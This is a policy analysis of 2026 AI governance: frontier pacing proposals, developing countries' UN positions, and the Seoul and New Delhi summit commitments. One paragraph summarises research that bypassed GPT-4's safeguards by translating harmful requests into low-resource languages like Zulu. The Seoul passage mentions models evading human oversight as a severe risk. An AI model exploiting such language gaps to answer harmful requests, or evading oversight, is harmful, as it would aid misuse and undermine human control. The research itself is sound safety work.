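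The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

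Amodei's plan leaves little for most developing countries to do. Barbados and Ghana are democracies, but they have no frontier company to slow down and so little to offer in negotiations over a slowdown. A slowdown by the leaders alone would at least let others catch up, but Amodei's plan would work against that. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, added that the government should block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China". They were concerned with China rather than countries like Kenya, but measures aimed at China can affect other countries too. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule, which also grew out of rivalry with China, would have capped sales to most of the world.

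Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists its proposals for legislation as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) complains that the essay rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland's group wants an early pause and a deal with China, so it would have preferred more, but the global part of the plan is the only part in which most developing countries could have a say.

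### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to the companies' warnings by arguing that the state would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He then began texting other heads of government. Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

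Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the result on September 21. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for three things:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
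3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

The signers repeat the warning that AI development could outrun the ability to manage it, but they ask for oversight rather than a slowdown. A government could therefore support this call and still oppose Amodei's.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. Five of the 20 countries were developing countries on the World Bank's July 2025 list: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Together they have about 230 million people, less than 4% of the developing world's population, and none of them is among the poorest countries.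 Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich but belong to the G77, also signed.

A missing signature is weak evidence of a country's position. Zeff and colleagues describe the leaders behind the push as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers, and Bangladesh or the Democratic Republic of Congo may be missing because nobody contacted them. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the larger powers that had not signed by the next day: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Several of these countries surely knew about the call.

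The signatures from developing countries are more useful evidence than the missing ones. Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and William Ruto of Kenya signed the call for mandatory testing of frontier models, so the leaders of two of Africa's largest economies did not regard such rules as an attack on poor countries. They gave up little by signing, because neither country has a frontier company, and the second demand offers them something they lack. The text also partly answers the objection that AI rules serve a rich-country agenda, since the signers promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. But it commits no money and sets no deadline, and Western leaders had drafted it before most of the world's governments saw it.

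### What eight governments asked for

Two days after the call appeared, the UN Security Council held a session on AI. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Leaders were giving their yearly speeches to the General Assembly that week. Dunya News reports that Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the Assembly's debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from 5 four years earlier.

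The eight replies below come from Jahangir and Hendrix's collection of government statements and from reports of the Security Council session. Barbados is included, although the World Bank classifies it as high-income, because it is a small island state and speaks for the same side in this dispute.

| Government | Main request in September 2026 | Signed the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch |
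|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Yes |
| Pakistan | Regulation, especially of military AI, settled in UN forums open to every state | No |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | No |
| South Africa | An African part in writing the rules, and more industry at home | Yes |
| DR Congo | A part in writing the norms, and a fund for capacity building | No |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | No |
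| Nigeria | An approach that does not start from the risks | No |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance | No |

Türkiye went furthest toward a binding obligation. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster toward a UN convention. Türkiye had also signed the more modest Finnish and Norwegian call, which is evidence that it was not asking for a convention to put off smaller steps. A request for a universal treaty can serve that purpose because such treaties take years and the United States had rejected international control of AI at the Security Council that week.

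Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, which is close to what Amodei asked for. He also wanted guardrails, regulations and measures to stop military AI from causing war by miscalculation, Geo News reports. He objected to who would decide, saying that because all would bear the risks, decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Pakistan's position is easy to misreport when the line about gatekeeping is quoted without the rest of the speech.

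Pakistan's record fits the speech. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council a year earlier that AI applications without meaningful human control should be prohibited, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). In November 2026 its envoy asked the Council for guardrails and for human control of nuclear weapons, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). In an earlier disarmament speech, the *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, Pakistan asked whether humans will keep control of the "off switch". Limits on military AI would also help Pakistan because India, its larger and richer neighbor, can outspend it. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organization that China is setting up, which gives it another reason to prefer forums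 that Washington doesn't lead. But Pakistan can gain from these rules and still sincerely want them.

The Finnish and Norwegian text allows an early concession test of Pakistan's position. Its third demand, an institution built by UN members, is a first step toward what Dar asked for, and the call is still open to new signers. If work on such an institution begins with every state included and Pakistan joins, that will be good evidence that its complaint was about exclusion, but if it finds a new reason to stay away, its talk of gatekeeping will look strategic.

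Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made the argument about voice most clearly. Mottley supported rules, saying that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Barbados also agreed to host the second in-person meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI in November. This is a small contribution, but a government trying to stall would have little reason to make it.

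South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa "must have a stake" in the rules and tied this to processing more of the continent's minerals in Africa. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, most of which comes from Congolese mines. By the standard that Depledge applied to the climate talks, this looks like hard bargaining, because both governments named something the AI industry needs and something they want in return. Suminwa also made a specific request by backing a proposed fund for capacity building, and donors could test Congo's sincerity by paying into it. UN secretary-general António Guterres had put the fund's target at $3 billion when he spoke in New Delhi in February.

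Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. That request is compatible with strict AI rules or with none. Governments that want money often take no position on regulation, and a company or great power that offers the money can then claim their support on that issue too. Rahman's request does not amount to such support.

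Nigeria's reply is the hardest of the eight to classify. Vice President Kashim Shettima refused to surrender the country's future "to paranoia", but he named no rule that Nigeria opposes and no change that would satisfy it. Taken alone, that statement fails the remedy test. Shettima also conceded, however, that AI could serve "to wage war", and set that beside what it could do for healthcare, education and farming. He may have been arguing about emphasis, because his young country hears more about AI's dangers than about its uses. Nigeria had already signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier risks. A lobbyist could quote Shettima against any safety law, but the speech doesn't support that use.

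### Argentina's case against early rules

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, an economist of the libertarian Austrian school, objects for a different reason. He told the General Assembly that giving governments control over AI innovation means granting some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". On this view, regulators can't know in advance which inventions will turn out well, but they can stop other people from finding out, so rules written before any harm has occurred are mostly guesses backed by force. Milei promised that Argentina would hold off on rules until they proved necessary, give businesses that use AI agents "limited liability", and lower their taxes.

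The passage doesn't mention rich countries writing rules for poor ones. Milei would presumably object just as much to a law written in Buenos Aires, so he isn't making the rich-country-agenda objection, and counting Argentina among its supporters would overstate their number. He openly fails the remedy test, since no amendment would make an early rule acceptable to him. He does better on the consistency test, because his government has cut regulation across the economy since December 2023 and his speech to foreign diplomats matches what he tells voters. He also has something to gain. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data center project in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion.

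Liability is the weak point of the case. People who oppose early rules usually argue that courts can make a company pay after it does harm, and that this prospect will make it careful. The machine transcript of the speech doesn't make clear what "limited liability" means. It could mean only the ordinary company form, which protects shareholders' savings but still lets victims sue the company. It could also mean a cap on what the company owes, in which case Argentina would be removing the safeguard that makes it reasonable to do without early rules. Relying on courts also works better for harms they can put right than for the kind Amodei described, where the company responsible could pay for only a small part of the damage.

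### The Geneva Dialogue and the demand for stronger rules

The September complaints had been raised before. In July, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 so that every member state could discuss the subject. Guterres opened it by calling for harmonized rules and warning about the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies, according to Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026).

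*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), by Liz Orembo, a Kenyan researcher who helps draft Kenya's AI policy, describes the session on safety. The organizers had framed the session around making national frameworks compatible. Scientists warned that frontier models could deceive people, and a middle group of countries argued for common standards, but most governments of developing countries talked about power and capacity. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and a South African asked for frameworks that reflected developing countries' conditions. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

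That last remark explains how an honest safety agenda could leave poor countries out. Orembo separates the risks of a model, such as its ability to hack, from the risks of deploying it in a particular place. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a country whose language nobody tested. The UN's scientific panel on AI described machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in the preliminary report it presented at Geneva. The panel also found that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. Safety institutes in rich countries seldom study those places. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because most of the continent's 54 countries could not afford their own. She partly blames governments that have stayed out of the international network of such institutes, which Kenya has joined.

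The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the meeting. It is not binding, so no government has to act on the demands it includes. The next round is in New York in May 2027.

Civil society groups were blunter than the diplomats. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of campaigners, called the current direction of AI neocolonial and said that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data center capacity. They asked governments to end "AI extractivism", meaning the taking of minerals, data and cheap labor from developing countries, and to address corporate impunity. They also asked for fairer data rules, publicly owned computing power, and "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under that principle, which comes from the 1992 climate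 convention, every country has duties, but those that did most to cause the problem and have the most money have heavier ones.

This is the angriest version of the rich-country-agenda objection, and it leads to a demand for more regulation. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* makes the same argument and calls for precaution, corporate accountability and a binding global agreement. The essay attacks India's 2026 summit for trusting in voluntary measures by industry, and dismisses the safety promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 as empty. It goes too far on Seoul, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others did publish safety frameworks, but it is right that the companies were free to revise them.

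These groups easily pass the remedy test, but it is more doubtful that they have the consent of the people they speak for. No electorate chose them, and they call for "a South-led AI paradigm" on behalf of several billion people, most of whom have never heard of either coalition. Some governments in their own regions, including Argentina's, want the opposite.

### What polls and votes add

Opinion surveys are one way to check whether people want what others ask for on their behalf. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. About 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters expected international laws. People in emerging economies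 trusted AI more and were more hopeful about it than people in rich ones.

So Shettima's impatience with gloomy talk probably matches the public mood in Nigeria, while Milei's opposition to early rules has less support among people in developing countries than one might think from the speeches. But the survey was done online, and in poorer countries such samples lean toward educated people in cities, who are the most likely to have used AI. Their views may differ from those of a farmer without an internet connection.

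In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Ten of the 25 countries are European, which raises the EU's figure. Even so, people did not distrust rules just because a rich region wrote them. The survey came before the 2026 call to slow frontier AI and did not ask whether AI companies should slow down, so it does not show whether the public in Lagos or Dhaka agrees with its government.

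Votes on autonomous weapons are a better measure of what governments want, because the issue puts them in a position similar to the one they face on frontier AI. A few rich or powerful countries build most of these weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, and many other countries fear being attacked with them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks in New York. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to press for the completion of a draft that could lead to treaty negotiations. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Only about 60 UN members are high-income, so at least 100 of the votes in favor each time came from developing countries.

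Regional groups have gone further than the resolutions. The Economic Community of West African States, to which Nigeria belongs, called in 2024 for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Caribbean governments, including Barbados, had done so in 2023, and Pakistan had asked for a ban as early as 2013. This record supports the governments of developing countries when they say they want binding rules on dangerous technology and a part in writing them.

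Two of the eight governments look different by this measure. Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI but abstained in 2025. It is a major exporter of armed drones, and it seems more willing to accept limits on frontier AI, an industry it doesn't have, than on drones. This is the clearest inconsistency among the eight, and it suggests Türkiye might withhold support if the convention ever covered Turkish products. Argentina also abstained, but its position had changed with its president. In 2023, under the government before Milei's, it joined other Latin American and Caribbean states in calling for a treaty.

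The comparison is limited because a country gives up little by voting for a resolution, especially if it has no such weapons. A government can also want to ban killer robots but want no restrictions on the AI that runs its tax office. The votes show that these governments are willing to limit powerful countries by treaty, but not that they would accept limits that hurt their own interests.

### Who would bear the cost of a slowdown

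Pacing would directly restrain a few companies, most of them American, and some Chinese companies too if global coordination succeeded. No other developing country has a company that it would slow. Geo News paraphrased Dar as speaking of others "held back through restrictions", but a limit on frontier training would not by itself restrict anyone in Pakistan, so any harm there would have to be indirect.

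One way a slowdown could harm poor countries is by delaying the economic gains from AI. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions, according to Dunya News. If the gain came evenly, at 0.4% a year, and a slowdown delayed all of it by two years, the longer end of what Amodei hopes for, the region's output would be about 0.8% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a significant loss for a poor region. But it is close to the worst case, because much of the gain would come from spreading existing models, and the World Bank says gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills have to close first.

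A slowdown might also prevent harm. Wiaterek and colleagues use an estimate that the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica cost 2.4% of a year's GDP, which is three times that 0.8%, though for one year only. Nobody knows how much a slowdown would lower the odds of something similar or worse, and the most alarming forecast comes from the head of a company that sells AI. A finance minister in a poor country could reasonably decide for or against a slowdown.

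Poor countries could also lose open-weight models, on which most of their developers build. Berkowitz reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who opposes Amodei's plan, read it as a case to "stop open source". The Finnish and Norwegian text doesn't mention open-weight models, but mandatory testing before release would presumably apply to them. Evaluators may well be stricter with these models because their developers can never recall them. If Chinese and American companies stopped publishing their weights as a result, a start-up in Nairobi would have to rent its models from abroad on the owner's terms, and the warning about gatekeeping would have come true.

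Restricted access to chips is the third way a slowdown could hurt developing countries, and Anthropic's own proposals make this fear more reasonable. A government that limits the pace at home has a motive to keep chips from countries that don't, and a rule aimed at China can easily affect its trading partners too. How much the pacing call threatens developing countries therefore depends mostly on the measures that might accompany it. Bot Populi argues that most of the world cannot catch up with or without a slowdown, partly because a single advanced chip costs 60 to 75% of yearly income per person in some countries. If that is right, a frontier slowdown takes very little from most countries, and the stronger complaint is the one Mottley and Dar made about who writes the rules.

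## India and the turn of the AI summits from safety to impact

In September 2026 Mottley and Dar asked for a say in the rules for AI. Seven months earlier, India had hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi, chosen its themes and steered its declaration, so a developing country had already been in charge of writing an international AI text. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, more than at any earlier summit. The AI companies that attended promised much less about safety than companies had in Seoul in 2024.

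### What governments agreed to at each summit

None of the four summits produced a binding obligation, so their texts differ only in what governments and companies said they would do and in how precisely they said it.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including India, China and the United States, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses few firm verbs. Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to explain how they will manage the risks. They also welcome policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, so development was on the agenda from the start, though it took up only a few lines.

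The Seoul summit of May 2024 is some of the best evidence for the complaint that poor countries lack a voice in AI rules. Leaders of ten rich countries and the EU issued the main declaration. India joined only the next day, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples of such capabilities included helping someone make biological weapons and evading human oversight. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in Paris.

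The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. In it, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission only "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). India co-chaired the summit with France. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and within months both had removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models.

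New Delhi's declaration of February 2026 has seven themes, most of them tied to a charter, platform or set of principles that governments "take note of". The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times but not the word "safety". In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Word counts are a crude measure, but these show that most of the decline came before the New Delhi summit.

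### The companies' promises in Seoul and New Delhi

The companies' promises changed more than the governments' did. In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The text is reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. In New Delhi, 13 companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The fullest account is *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) by The Asia Group, a consultancy that advises companies on Asian markets. It names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

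| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | Assess frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | No promise |
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain the choice | No promise |
| Safeguards | Describe the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds | No promise |
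| Stopping | Not develop or deploy a model at all if no measure can keep its risks below the thresholds | No promise |
| Responsibility inside the company | Assign roles and resources for all of the above | No promise |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework, and explain how outsiders take part in judging risks, if they do | Report progress, probably through the reporting system that the G7 set up |
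| Usage data | No promise | Publish anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use AI |
| Languages | No promise | Strengthen tests across languages, cultures and local contexts |
| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Usage findings due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027 |

The promise to stop is the only one in either text that could make a company give up a product. It has large gaps, since each company sets its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and can change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Still, an outsider can compare a company's published threshold with what the company later does.

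A company can keep all of the New Delhi commitments without changing its models. For example, it could find that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Marathi and release it anyway. Signatories also have flexibility in choosing tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the Seoul and the New Delhi commitments, and the New Delhi set did not cancel the Seoul one. The Indian developers signed only the New Delhi commitments, which is reasonable because the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and no Indian model does.

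### How far companies kept them

Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had published no safety framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the 12 companies that did publish. IBM, Mistral and Samsung signed in the first round but are not on the list.

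Many of the published frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 51%, almost three times the median. The paper also found some commitments worded too loosely to tell whether companies had kept them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy). These graders want stricter rules, so they probably mark severely, but anyone can read the frameworks and check the grades.

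The Seoul promises may have mattered more as a model for legislators. In 2025 California's SB 53 made safety frameworks a legal duty for the largest developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for them. By then a dozen companies had written safety frameworks, so it was hard to argue to lawmakers that the requirement was impossible to meet. New Delhi's weak promise on multilingual testing could become important if it served as a model for legislators in the same way.

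It is too early to say that any company has broken its New Delhi promises, since the only deadline is the Geneva summit. The leading companies had already begun the promised work before they made the promises. Anthropic had been publishing statistics on how people use its models since February 2025. OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025 and a set of test questions in 12 Indian languages two months later.

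Some newer work came with the summit. Anthropic announced tests designed with Karya, which pays rural Indians to produce language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which makes software for courts. Cohere's research lab released open-weight models covering more than 70 languages. This work is useful, but companies that want Indian customers had reasons to do it without a summit.

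### India's case

A model that works well in English and badly in Bhojpuri is a hazard to the people who rely on it in Bhojpuri. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, use the example of tuberculosis, which is much rarer in the West than in India, where about a quarter of the world's cases occur. A test of medical knowledge written for American users and then translated into Hindi may never check whether a model recognizes the disease. A developer's model could therefore pass every test a Californian regulator devised and still give bad advice to a very large number of patients.

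Neglected languages are also a weak point in the safeguards that rich countries care about most. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. A terrorist in a rich country could do the same with a translation program, so testing safeguards in Zulu protects people there as well as in South Africa.

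Researchers had asked for multilingual testing long before any government adopted it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), by a team at Microsoft's laboratory in India, sorted about 2,500 languages by how much digital material existed in each and put 88% of them, with more than a billion speakers, in the lowest group. Bhatia and colleagues credit the New Delhi commitment to years of work by language researchers and campaigners. The demand for multilingual testing therefore passes the funding test better than most in this dispute, because its origins are public and much older than the summit.

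India's argument about jobs addresses one of the better complaints about frontier rules, that neither SB 53 nor the European code covers the automation of outsourced work. In *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Lan (2026) reports that India's software service exports reached $221.4 billion in the financial year 2025–26 and that there was a net loss of 1,427 jobs in one quarter. That loss is tiny in an industry that employs more than five million people, and a Chinese state paper has reason to dwell on Indian troubles. But a government that could see which tasks customers were handing to AI would have some warning before the losses became large. AI companies hold that information, and the first New Delhi commitment would make them publish some of it.

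Indian officials also want to use AI in public services. At the summit they presented 170 examples of AI in use in fields such as health, farming and schooling, and launched a platform for checking medical models against Indian health data. A country with too few doctors has a good reason to focus a summit on these uses.

Finally, Singh and colleagues argue that India, as host, showed a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation over technology and win wide agreement. Every G7 country endorsed the declaration, as did China and Russia. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also used the occasion to start a network for AI safety research suited to developing countries.

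The list of endorsing countries is weaker evidence of consent among the countries India spoke for. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states endorsed the declaration, and Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, did not. Of the eight governments whose UN replies are compared above, only Bangladesh endorsed it. Some absences mean little, since ministries can be slow and Pakistan was never likely to sign an Indian declaration. But India's text won more support in Europe than in Africa.

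### The charge that companies got off lightly

*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat from Seoul. It also contrasts them with company heads' statements that week. Altman said early forms of superintelligence might be "a couple of years away", while his company signed a commitment about usage statistics. According to *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*, Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the commitments but objected that they "do not yet address the hard questions".

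On this view, the companies gained more than they gave up. They appeared beside India's prime minister as partners of the developing world, and most of them were already performing the duties they took on. The focus on inclusion made the arrangement hard to criticize, because anyone who called the commitments weak could seem to be belittling Indian languages.

One reply is that a modest promise every company keeps might do more good than a strong one that some ignore, since eight of 20 signatories missed the main Seoul deadline. But 12 companies did publish frameworks, and nobody can know before Geneva whether the modest promise will do better. Changing the subject also has a drawback, because the summits were an obvious place to ask the eight what had happened, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the Seoul commitments.

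The Indian government argued in its defense that earlier summits, including Paris, had failed to reach consensus, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. Paris did fail, but at Bletchley the United States and China both accepted a text that warned of catastrophe. The American position changed between those two summits, and by 2026 a host probably could not get both strong safety language and an American signature. France had gone without the signature, and India gave up the safety language instead. A host that wants to bring the great powers together might well choose as India did.

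This defense doesn't cover the companies' commitments, which didn't need an American signature. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, and every large AI company wants to sell there. India's ministers could have asked the companies to publish results in each of the country's 22 officially listed languages, or to promise to fix serious failures before release. Either request would have served the summit's theme. India asked for much less than its bargaining position allowed, unless the companies refused larger requests in private.

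Others defend the outcome as a start. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about AI risks for years, called any commitments "a good sign" and hoped for binding agreements later. The summit's working group on trust proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools for developing countries, which became the "Trusted AI Commons" in the declaration. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* praises the emphasis on usage data and languages as matching the organization's research, though large AI companies founded the organization.

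Bhatia and colleagues are best placed to judge the commitments because they wanted multilingual testing before the companies promised it. They call the commitments "an essential first step" but worry that companies will treat them as a formality. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, regular publication of detailed results, and legal protection for outside researchers. Their cause gave the summit its inclusive theme, and they asked for heavier duties on companies than India did.

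### India's record at home

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 match what the government said at the summit. They advise against a separate AI law for now, rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles. They also list loss of control over AI systems as a risk and propose a national database of AI incidents. The government is unlikely to have invented its preference for voluntary measures to please visiting executives, since it published the guidelines three months before they came.

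India does write binding AI rules when it sees a reason to. Under rules that took effect on February 20, 2026, during the summit, online platforms must label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. They must also remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36. Platforms that don't comply can lose their legal protection against liability for what their users post. The rules apply to small Indian platforms as well as to Google and Meta, so the government evidently does not believe that binding AI rules always hold back a developing country.

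The difference may reflect the guidelines' preference for acting on harms that have already appeared, since faked videos of Indian politicians and film stars were circulating. It may also be self-interested, because rules on deepfakes give ministers more power over online speech, while rules on frontier developers would apply to foreign companies that India wants as investors.

India's change of mind about thresholds is harder to reconcile with its earlier conduct. In Seoul, its government agreed that models able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and it agreed to work on shared thresholds. It could have put those thresholds on the agenda in 2026 but didn't. The United States and Britain had signed the same statement and also lost interest, but India, as host, had more say over the agenda.

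India has long and consistently resisted international rules that would restrict it. It never signed the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. India complained, fairly, that the 1968 treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred everyone else, but it also wanted the bomb and built one. Its fifty-year record fits principle and self-interest equally well.

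The cost test shows India's priorities more clearly. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI program. Computing power got 44% of the money, a platform for datasets 2%, and "Safe and Trusted AI" 0.2%, or roughly $2.5 million. India also separately funds Bhashini, a translation program launched in 2022, so it spends more on language than the dataset figure suggests. By the summit the mission had provided more than 38,000 specialized AI chips at subsidized prices. Its target for the end of 2026 was 100,000. India is spending substantially on its stated aim of widening access, but its safety budget is so small that it can hardly claim to be pursuing safety by another route.

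Spending on access does not guarantee that anyone gains it. *Hyperscaler Heaven* (2026), by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, finds that India's domestic computing capacity is severely underused despite the subsidies, and describes a 20-year tax holiday behind the country's data center boom. The government is giving up future public revenue to attract investment, which shows how much it wants the companies it was asking for commitments. The summit brought investment pledges of more than $200 billion. On February 20 India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, and India and the United States promised each other rules that put growth ahead of restriction.

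India therefore had strong commercial reasons for light rules, but a government that wants investment can also be sincerely concerned about language or jobs. India's dependence on foreign technology may also have limited what it could ask for. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that most countries cannot realistically achieve complete AI sovereignty, meaning full control over the AI they use.

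India hosted another summit in September 2026, of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, MK (2026) reports that the leaders' declaration recognized AI's risks and called for access, safety and cooperation, but offered no restraint on frontier development. The declaration was probably not a reply to the call for pacing, because Amodei's essay came out only two days before the column and diplomats settle such texts in advance. India had more time to consider the Finnish and Norwegian call later that month, and was not among its signatories at the launch.

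Indians disagree about whether their government should do more about AI safety. Amitabh Kant, who was India's chief negotiator in the G20, argues that the country should use AI in areas like health and education and needn't build the biggest models, according to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think wider adoption and its consequences concern India more immediately than a slowdown. But a Hindustan Times column urged India to shape global AI safety through its own legislation, and *Ahimsa against extinction*, a Business Standard column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, argued that the country cannot be a bystander to superintelligence.

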